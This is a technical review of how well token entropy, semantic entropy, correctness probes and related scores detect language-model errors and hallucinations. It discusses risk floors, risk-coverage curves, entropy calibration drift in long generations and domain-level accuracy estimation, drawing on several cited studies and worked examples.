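Semantic entropy is exactly zero when all the sampled answers have the same meaning. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and MedicalQA, which is adapted from multiple-choice medical questions. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute semantic entropy and had a language model judge a separate answer generated at low temperature.

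On TriviaQA, semantic entropy ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC from 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B. The average AUROC over the four models was lower on BioASQ (0.760) and MedicalQA (0.702). But many of Qwen3 4B's TriviaQA answers, some right and some wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. A threshold can't separate tied scores, so the system has to accept all of these answers or none.

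Ma and colleagues found that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers were wrong when all samples agreed. Ten samples can also agree, giving an estimated entropy of zero, when the model is uncertain. If one answer has a probability of 0.93 and another has the rest, the true entropy is 0.37 bits, but all ten samples will be the first answer 48% of the time. More samples would reveal some of these cases, but they wouldn't help with a wrong answer that has a probability of 0.9999.

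To separate the ties, Ma and colleagues use the scores the model computes before softmax. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so softmax discards the overall size of the scores. They argue that this size reflects how well training has covered a subject, and they treat low scores as a sign of uncertainty. On questions where all samples agreed, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition, while their measure reached between 0.59 and 0.67 in four tests. Their measure therefore helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but most of the overlap between the two remains.

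Confident errors also limit what a system can achieve by refusing to answer. Ministral 8B got about half of the BioASQ questions wrong, and Phillips and colleagues found that no entropy-based filter could bring the error rate among accepted answers down to 15% without rejecting nearly all of them. When they set a threshold to meet a strict target on one part of the data, the error rate on the rest stayed well above the target. Each part had only 150 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a stricter threshold can't help once the remaining answers, right and wrong, are all confident.

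### Which detector can find which error

Chauhan sorts errors by whether the model repeats the same wrong answer and whether it assigns high probability to the answer's tokens. We can use the four combinations to predict which detectors can work. In the table, "agreement" means comparing several sampled answers, and a "judge" is another language model that assesses the answer.

| Error type | Sampled answers | Token confidence | What can detect it |
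|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Vary | High | Agreement, judge |
| Entrenched | Same | High | Independently trained judge |
| Confabulation | Vary | Low | Agreement, token probability, judge |
| Knotted | Same | Low | Token probability, judge |

Sampling several answers helps most with the type of error called drift. A model can begin each answer with a different name, then give every following token a high probability. Average token entropy is then low, even though the answers contradict each other. An entrenched error produces neither high entropy nor contradictory answers, so detecting it requires a judge that has not learned the same false claim.

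Chauhan tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four question sets. One set had 500 SelfAware questions with no known answer, and 88% to 93% of the responses counted as confident fabrications. The entrenched group contained 62% of the responses for Llama and about 71% for GPT-4o and Gemini. The GPT-4o and Gemini figures are weaker evidence because every response from those two models had an agreement score of 0, so only token confidence determined its group.

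On PopQA, between 53% and 87% of the questions about popular subjects were in the entrenched group, but the groups include right answers as well as wrong ones. The model usually gives right answers repeatedly and with high confidence too. The sorting is therefore more useful for choosing detectors than for estimating how common each type of error is.

Almost none of the scores worked on the unanswerable questions. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores that Chauhan tried, including those from judges, had an AUROC below 0.5. Chauhan recommends identifying such questions beforehand and either refusing to answer them or running a search. That seems right, since combining the scores didn't help either.

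### Invented citations

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that models produce invented citations with lower entropy than real ones, which reverses the usual relationship between entropy and error. An invented reference needs only a common surname, a recent year and a familiar format, all easy to predict, while a real one requires a particular name and title that the model may be unsure of. A filter that flags high-entropy tokens would then flag the real references first.

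The explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no separate figures for it. Its 200 test questions include 25 about invented references but no category about real ones, so the two can't be compared. Its chart captions are also inconsistent about whether invented answers in general have higher or lower entropy. Across all the questions, half answerable and half designed to prompt invention, token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757 for four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

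Mason and Anand propose looking up each cited source, which makes sense whether or not the reversal is common. With enough effort to check 30% of the answers, adding this lookup raised the system's accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8%. With enough effort to check only 10%, it lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 81.1%.

A refusal such as "I don't know" can also have very low entropy. In a test of whole answers, it is best to count refusals separately. Otherwise, a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions will fill the lowest bins with refusals, and the result will depend on whether the evaluator counts them as right or wrong.

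### Can accuracy change while entropy stays flat?

*Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (Gamal Eldin, 2026) makes the more sweeping claim that token entropy carries no information about which answers are wrong. The main experiment gave three Llama models 18 physics and mathematics tasks, six at each of three difficulty levels. The easiest were textbook questions, and the hardest used invented laws of nature. A second experiment gave GPT-4o mini 1,000 mathematics problems per level.

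| Model | Mean entropy in nats (easy, middle, hard) | Accuracy (easy, middle, hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.339, 0.361, 0.357 | 67%, 17%, 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.360, 0.354, 0.332 | 67%, 0%, 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.091, 0.103, 0.102 | 100%, 67%, 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.172, 0.167, 0.186 | 95%, 82%, 62% |

Accuracy runs from 0% to 100% across the table, while mean entropy moves by at most 0.028 nats (0.04 bits) within any model.

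The Llama models wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.1, but this probably did not cause the flatness by pushing every entropy towards zero. When Gamal Eldin repeated the tasks at 0.3 and 1.0, the middle level's entropy stayed between 0.90 and 1.15 times that of the easy level. GPT-4o mini gave a similar result at its default settings. The size of the values also suggests that the software reported probabilities from before the temperature was applied. At a temperature of 0.1, a split of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes practically certain, so an average of 0.34 nats would require something like an exact tie between two tokens at half of all positions.

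Averaging over whole answers is a more likely explanation. Suppose a hard problem raises the entropy by 0.5 nats at the ten tokens in a 300-token solution where the model chooses a method. The mean rises by only 0.017 nats, about as much as it varied for GPT-4o mini. Averaging in the routine words and symbols may therefore hide a strong signal at those ten positions. The calculation also used only the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position, rescaled to add up to 1.

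The Llama experiment was too small to show that entropy is flat. With six tasks per level, the 3B model's mean entropy had to change by about 0.1 nats to be distinguishable from chance. Gamal Eldin had also decided in advance to call any range below 0.1 nats flat, so the 70B model's entropy, which averaged about 0.1 nats, could have almost doubled and still counted as flat.

More importantly, equal averages between levels don't show whether entropy separates right from wrong answers within a level. GPT-4o mini got 382 of the hardest problems wrong and 618 right, and the wrong answers could have had higher entropy than the right ones without changing the comparison between levels. Only an AUROC within each level would show this, and the paper doesn't report one. Gamal Eldin also argues from theory that entropy depends only on the model, the temperature and the preceding text, and so can't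 depend on whether the answer is correct. This doesn't follow, because some texts are harder to continue correctly than others, and entropy can vary with that difficulty.

The results do suggest that the average entropy of whole answers shouldn't be the only measure used to detect when users move from easy problems to hard ones. It may hardly change even as accuracy falls from 95% to 62%.

### Read the errors and count them by type

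The easiest check is to read the confident errors. In the ten-bin example, the lowest-entropy bin has only 80 errors, so one person can read them all with some surrounding text. In higher bins, a random sample of errors from many documents is enough.

Reading the errors can reveal their different causes, which the error rate combines into one number. Suppose 30 of the 80 errors are misprints or stray line breaks in the reference text. The model is still overconfident about the text, because a calibrated model would have allowed for misprints, but these 30 don't matter to someone who wants correct facts. The other 50 might be false claims, patterns applied to the wrong case, or a name that the model gets wrong throughout one document.

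Counting errors by token type can show where to look further. Here is an invented breakdown of the lowest bin:

| Token type | Tokens | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Punctuation | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% |
| Numbers | 500 | 35 | 7% |
| Other | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% |

Numbers make up 5% of the bin but 44% of its errors. Checking all 500 numbers would find about 35 errors, while checking 500 tokens at random would find about four. The error rate among the remaining 9,500 tokens would be 0.47%, compared with 0.8% for the whole bin. Because we chose numbers after seeing the results, this way of selecting tokens needs a test on new documents.

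*Beyond the Fork* (Cui, 2025), a blog post by a University of Toronto student, describes a similar search that doesn't use a reference text. Cui compared more than 300,000 tokens from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the predictions of a stronger Qwen3 model on difficult mathematics problems. The tokens with low entropy and strong disagreement were either formatting, such as the marker that opens a formula, or words that commit to an approach, such as "To" and "First". These tokens were more common in solutions with a wrong final answer.

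However, disagreement with a stronger model isn't necessarily an error, since the two models may just format formulas differently. Cui also ranked tokens by disagreement divided by entropy, which can give a trivial difference a huge score when entropy is close to zero. The method is good for finding candidates to read, but a person still has to decide which are mistakes.

### Draw a risk–coverage curve

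A risk–coverage curve shows how many errors a filter lets through. We accept the tokens with the lowest entropy first and keep adding more. Coverage is the share accepted so far, and risk is the error rate among them. For the ten-bin example:

| Bins accepted | Coverage | Implied risk | Actual risk | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 80 |
| 1–2 | 20% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 230 |
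| 1–3 | 30% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 630 |
| 1–5 | 50% | 6.4% | 7.3% | 3,630 |
| 1–10 | 100% | 31.0% | 31.1% | 31,130 |

Suppose a user can tolerate an error rate of 0.5%. The two lowest bins together have more than twice that rate, even though the model's confidence implies they are safe to accept. Accepting only the lowest bin still gives an error rate of 0.8%, and if its 80 errors are spread evenly over the bin, no stricter entropy threshold will reduce it. Phillips and colleagues call such a minimum a risk floor.

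The left end of the curve matters most here, but a single summary number can hide it. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. In the example, with the ten bins as steps, the area is 0.120. If the lowest bin had 10 errors instead of 80, the area would fall only to 0.118. Phillips and colleagues therefore also report target calibration error. For each target risk between 5% and 30%, they set a threshold on one part of the data and measure the actual risk on another. They then average the absolute differences between the target and actual risks.

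A strict target also needs many labelled examples. If none of 150 accepted answers is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 2% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600 accepted answers with no errors, and more if errors cluster.

### Train a probe on correctness

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer will be correct. It can use information that entropy leaves out. Phillips and colleagues trained one for each model and question set, using the internal state just before the answer begins, so a system could refuse before writing anything. They then combined the probe's score with semantic entropy in a second small classifier. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

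| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The probe helped most with Qwen, the model with the clear cluster of wrong answers at zero entropy. It gave many of those wrong answers a high risk score. For Llama and Ministral, combining the probe with semantic entropy ranked answers slightly worse than semantic entropy alone, though with 150 test questions such small differences may be due to chance.

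Adding the probe helped more with a score that takes less compute, the average surprisal of the answer's tokens. For Ministral on BioASQ, it reduced that score's target calibration error from 0.187 to 0.070, but reduced semantic entropy's only from 0.071 to 0.061. A probe is therefore most useful where drawing ten answers to every question would take too much compute. On MedicalQA, where the models were right only about a fifth of the time, the combination didn't reliably bring the error rate closer to its target.

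The probe needs labels; Phillips and colleagues used 700 judged answers for each model and question set. Simhi and colleagues also developed a probe-based method, and it handled the confident errors they studied better than existing methods did.

A probe may fail on questions unlike its training data. Chauhan trained one on the final layer of Llama 3 8B, using TriviaQA answers. Its AUROC was 0.72 on TriviaQA but 0.44 on the unanswerable SelfAware questions. A probe on an earlier layer reached 0.63, so the internal state still held some information. Probes may be unable to detect some errors at all. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found a class of false answers whose internal states largely overlap with those of factual ones.

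Tokens in a reference text need no manual labeling, because the text shows which predictions were wrong. Anyone who has stored the model's final hidden states can train a probe on them to predict these errors. The probe needs a separate test within the lowest bin, because a good AUROC over all tokens may only mean that it has learned to approximate entropy. Suppose that on new documents, where the lowest bin's error rate is still 0.8%, the probe flags 5% of the bin's tokens and catches half of its errors. The error rate among the remaining tokens is then about 0.42%, which no entropy threshold could achieve in the example.

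## Repeat the measurement on text the model writes

When a model writes, it predicts each token from its own earlier text, including any mistakes, instead of from a reference text. Suppose it writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and continues, "The capital has over five million people." Every token of that second sentence can have low entropy because the sentence is true of Sydney, even though it is false of the actual capital, Canberra.

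There is also no actual next token to compare with. The token the model wrote can't serve as the right answer, because the test would be circular. At a temperature of 1, a token with probability 0.7 comes up 70% of the time by construction, so any model would look perfectly calibrated. A model that always writes its most likely token would never make a top-1 error.

We therefore have to judge claims or whole answers. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, give the example "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia". It contains two claims, of which the date is right and the place is wrong. The measurement then has these steps:

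1. Generate answers with the sampling settings that users will have, and store each token's entropy from before those settings apply.
2. Split each answer into claims and check each claim against a source.
3. Give each claim the entropy of the tokens that carry it, such as the name or the date.
4. Sort the claims into bins by entropy, find the error rate in each bin, and resample whole answers for the error bars.

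A token's probability is the chance of one wording, not of a claim being true, so the bins have no implied error. The half-entropy test doesn't apply either. To turn entropy into an error rate, we have to fit a curve to claims already judged true or false and test it on new ones.

### Entropy calibration over generations

One check on generated text needs no judge. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compare two averages:

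entropy per token on the model's own text = log loss per token on human text

A model that satisfies this equation is entropy calibrated. Braverman and colleagues report both sides as perplexities. A perplexity is 2 raised to the number of bits, and it can be read as a number of equally likely next tokens. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long generations, a rise from 4.6 to 5.9 bits per token. Perplexity also rose for the three other models they tested.

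A model can be very accurate one token at a time and still drift a long way. Let ε be the amount by which its log loss exceeds the entropy of human text, in nats per token, T the length of the text and V the vocabulary size. Braverman and colleagues prove that

|log loss − entropy per token| ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln V + ln(1/ε)/T)

The bound holds for a model mixed with a tiny share, ε, of uniformly random text, so that no text has a probability too close to zero. With ε = 0.0001 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound allows a gap of up to 0.55 nats over 10 tokens, 1.6 over 100 and 4.8 over 1,000.

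Their worst case shows how this can happen. A model writes perfect text, but at each token it has a 1 in T chance of switching permanently to random tokens. With T = 1,000, this adds at most 0.0014 bits per token to the log loss on human text, which is hardly noticeable. But in generated texts of 1,000 tokens, about 37% of the tokens come after the switch on average. If normal text has 3 bits of entropy per token and random tokens have 15.6, the average entropy rises to about 7.6 bits per token.

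Entropy calibration is much weaker than calibration within bins, because only the averages have to match. Suppose log loss on human text is 2 bits, and a model has 0.5 bits of entropy in half of its output and 3.5 bits in the other half. Its average entropy is also 2 bits, so it counts as calibrated, although half of its text may be repetitive and the other half incoherent. The two averages also come from different texts, so comparing them can't show which generated claims are false.

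### Larger models drift almost as much

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang measured the drift in four families of base models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia), with sizes from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues took 5,000 examples, gave the model 128 tokens of the human text, preceded by the prompt for stories or the problem for code, and let it write up to 1,024 more tokens.

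As the text went on, log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly, while the models' entropy climbed and the gap between the two widened. Entropy climbed about as fast for large models as for small ones on prose, but more slowly for larger models on code.

Cao and colleagues summarised this with a power law, in which the calibration error is proportional to the model's size raised to some exponent. The exponent was around −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have an error about 11% smaller on prose and 50% smaller on code. The newer families did somewhat better, at about −0.13 and −0.35, but even at −0.13 a tenfold increase in size removes only a quarter of the error. Cao and colleagues suspect that changes in training data explain the difference, but only one of the four families, Pythia, has public training details.

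They also printed samples from Qwen2.5 14B. Excerpts with around 2.5 nats of entropy read like normal prose, and those with 5 nats or more were mostly gibberish. The low-entropy excerpts included a long list of storm names and what looks like a memorised article about a television episode. In another, at 0.8 nats, a battleship takes part in a 1940 operation "following" a war dated to 1941. So very high entropy is a good sign that text is gibberish, but low-entropy text doesn't always make sense either.

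### Why rare tokens might cause the drift

Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a deliberately simple model. It has seen m tokens in training and writes normally until it produces one that it saw only once. That unfamiliar token then derails everything after it. If the chance of derailing at each step is q, and derailed text has C bits more entropy, the average entropy at step t is about

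H₀ + q × t × C

where H₀ is the normal entropy. With q = 0.0001 and C = 5 bits, the average at the 1,000th token is about 0.5 bits too high.

More training data lowers q, but not by much if the text has a long tail of rare words. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α. Then the share of training tokens that occur exactly once is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). The share of things seen once also sets the error rate in the birthday theorem. For code, Cao and colleagues measured α = 1.5, so ten times as much data would cut q by more than half. For the stories, α was 1.11, so the same increase would cut q by only a fifth.

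The predicted exponents are −0.33 for code and −0.10 for stories, both fairly close to the measured ones. For Wikipedia, α was 0.92, which gives an exponent of +0.09, so the error should grow with size. This prediction is less convincing because the formula assumes an unlimited vocabulary, and the probabilities of infinitely many tokens can't add up to 1 when α is 1 or less. That leaves two usable datasets, which is little evidence for a law, and Cao and colleagues want more. Derailing on rare tokens remains a plausible mechanism.

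### What it costs to keep entropy down

Most systems avoid the drift by making unlikely tokens rarer. Lowering the temperature reduces their probabilities without excluding any of them. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

All of these make the model worse at predicting human text. In the Canberra row of the Australia example, the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 and "Canberra" 0.04. A temperature of 0.8 lowers the entropy from 0.32 to 0.17 bits but raises the surprisal of "Canberra" from 4.6 to 5.7 bits. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 leaves only "Sydney", so the model can never write the right answer.

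Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95 and found this trade-off throughout. They treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, since a model has a low loss only if it gives reasonable probability to everything people write. Instruction tuning, like a lower temperature, reduced entropy and raised log loss, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy. The pattern varied between model families. In Llama 3, instruction tuning increased the calibration error, possibly because of a problem with the tokenizer settings.

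The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that adjusting each token's probability according to the entropy of the text likely to follow it could calibrate entropy without raising log loss, if another model can predict that entropy. Their procedure is far too slow to use. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, developed a faster method that looks a limited number of tokens ahead for only a few candidates. They report better results than top-k and top-p sampling on creative writing, summaries and mathematics. These results don't show that the remaining entropy tracks errors, so a system with such a sampler needs its own test against judged claims.

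### Combine token entropies into a score for an answer

If we judge whole answers, we need one score per answer. The simplest choices are the mean of the token entropies, their maximum, their sum and the entropy of the first token. Here are three invented answers with 50 tokens each:

| Answer | Mean (bits) | Maximum | Sum | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: one false name at 4 bits, the rest at 0.2 | 0.28 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
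| Right: every token at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.3 |
| Right: first word at 4.5 bits, the rest at 0.1 | 0.19 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 4.5 |

None of the four scores ranks the wrong answer as the most uncertain. In the mean, 49 easy tokens dilute the effect of the false name. The wrong answer's maximum does fall on the false name, but the third answer has a higher maximum, only because there were many good ways to begin it.

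In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared such scores on mathematics and science questions. These are some of their AUROCs for picking out wrong answers. MATH and OlympiadBench are sets of competition problems:

| Model | Questions | Mean | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
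| Qwen3 8B | MATH | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss 20B | OlympiadBench | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

For Llama on MATH, the mean loses nearly all of the signal that the maximum picks up, but for gpt-oss the mean does better than the maximum. The sum has the highest AUROC in every row, but it is the mean times the number of tokens, so some of its success may come from wrong solutions being longer.

For short factual answers, measuring entropy at the first token can be enough, because that token often commits the model to a name. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. They skipped punctuation and labels such as "Answer:" and calculated the entropy of the first token with content from its 100 most likely candidates. The average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning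 among ten sampled answers. The advantage was statistically significant in only three of the six tests, but the first-token score requires generating one answer instead of eleven. Because it covers only the start of an answer, it would not help detect a later error, such as a false name in the third sentence of a biography.

### Use the whole distribution of entropies

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that any single average discards useful information. They collected 500 answers from each of ten models on each of eight question sets and had GPT-4.1 nano judge them. They pooled the token entropies of right and wrong answers separately and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The median gap was 0.10, which could mean, for example, that 80% of the tokens in right answers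 and 70% of those in wrong answers fall below the threshold where the two groups differ most.

A difference that small can be statistically significant with thousands of tokens, and it was in 72 of the 80 combinations. After subtracting each group's mean, Villani and colleagues found a significant difference in all 80, and they conclude that the shape of the distribution carries information beyond the mean. The subtraction may have created part of that difference. Token entropies tend to pile up near zero. If right answers average 0.30 nats and wrong ones 0.35, subtracting the means moves one pile to −0.30 and the other to −0.35, and the test then detects the 0.05-nat gap between them.

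Their detector combines the mean and the maximum:

score = √(F(mean) × F(maximum))

F(x) is the share of tokens in a set of reference answers whose entropy is at most x. If 70% of those tokens are below an answer's mean entropy and 99% are below its maximum, the answer's score is √(0.70 × 0.99) = 0.83.

The detector improves only slightly on plain mean entropy. In the detailed results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, it had the higher AUROC in 10 of 16 comparisons. The average improvement was about 0.005 and the largest was 0.021. Villani and colleagues built F from the same answers they used to test the detector, but a version that used no labels did equally well, so the reuse probably didn't inflate the results much.

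They also prove that the detector's error rates shrink exponentially as answers get longer. The proof treats the token entropies in an answer as independent draws from one distribution if the answer is correct and from another if it is wrong. A long biography with one false name doesn't fit this assumption, because nearly all of its tokens come from true statements.

### Look for the false name itself

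Yeh and colleagues built HalluEntity, a dataset for locating false details in a text. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, divided into 18,785 short units they call entities, such as a date, a name or a phrase like "strategic thinking". They labeled each entity true or false based on earlier fact-checks of each claim, using GPT-4o for a first pass and then correcting its labels by hand. About 15% of the entities were false.

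Yeh and colleagues ran 17 models over the biographies and averaged each score over the tokens of each entity. With Llama 3 8B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.57. A typical biography has 120 entities, 18 of them false. At the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, entropy flags about 90 entities and catches about 15 of the false ones, only slightly more than the 13 or 14 expected from checking 90 entities at random.

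One reason is that errors were more common late in a sentence, while the models were least confident at the beginning. False words made up 9% of the first six words of a sentence and 36% of the last six. A sentence can begin in many ways, but the end often requires a particular place or year, which the model may get wrong with high confidence.

The best method, Focus, reached an AUROC of 0.78. It scores only names and other keywords, adds entropy to surprisal, adjusts for how common each word is, and passes uncertainty on from earlier words to later ones that depend on them. At its best threshold, it flags about 31 entities per biography. These include 12 of the 18 false ones, and the other 19 or so are correct. Some of the gain in AUROC comes from ignoring words like "is" and "to", which are rarely false. An AUROC calculated for names alone would show how much of the improvement remains.

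The models in this test processed text that ChatGPT wrote, so their entropies measure uncertainty about another model's words. The results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model's entropy indicates which names are false in text it writes itself.

### Estimate accuracy for a whole domain

Scores that poorly predict whether a single answer is correct can still give a good estimate of accuracy across a large group of answers. For example, a classifier that assigns every answer the model's overall accuracy in the domain can't rank the answers, but its estimate for the domain as a whole is exactly right.

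Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used this idea to monitor models without marking their answers. Their method summarises the token entropies and probabilities of each answer in up to 17 numbers, including the mean, the maximum and several percentiles. A small classifier, trained on marked answers, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The average of these probabilities over a domain is the estimated accuracy. They tested nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of mathematics and science questions.

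In one test, they trained the classifier on an easy set (GSM8K) and a hard set (OlympiadBench), then estimated accuracy on the other eight. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5 Mini to 15 for gpt-oss 20B. Training on two sets of medium difficulty was worse, with errors of 9 to 19 points. These errors were almost unrelated to how well the classifier separated right from wrong answers within a domain.

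A simpler method, which counts an answer as right if its maximum entropy is below a threshold, had a median error of 8 points across all training sets, compared with 13 for the classifier. With mean entropy instead of maximum, the median error was 15 points. This fits the suspicion that averaging, rather than a lack of signal, kept entropy flat between easy and hard problems in Gamal Eldin's experiments.

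The results were less consistent on real conversations, where no answer key exists. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro took 1,300 turns from user chats in 11 categories and had GPT-5.4 Mini score the models' replies. They trained the method on ten categories at a time and predicted the average score in the eleventh. For four of the nine models, the predictions correlated with the judge's scores at 0.79 to 0.91, and answer length alone predicted the scores less well. For the other five, the correlations ran from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was clearly different from zero. The −0.22 was for Ministral 3 3B, whose estimates had been good on the mathematics and science questions. Anyone who wants to monitor a model this way should first check the estimates against judged samples of that model's traffic.
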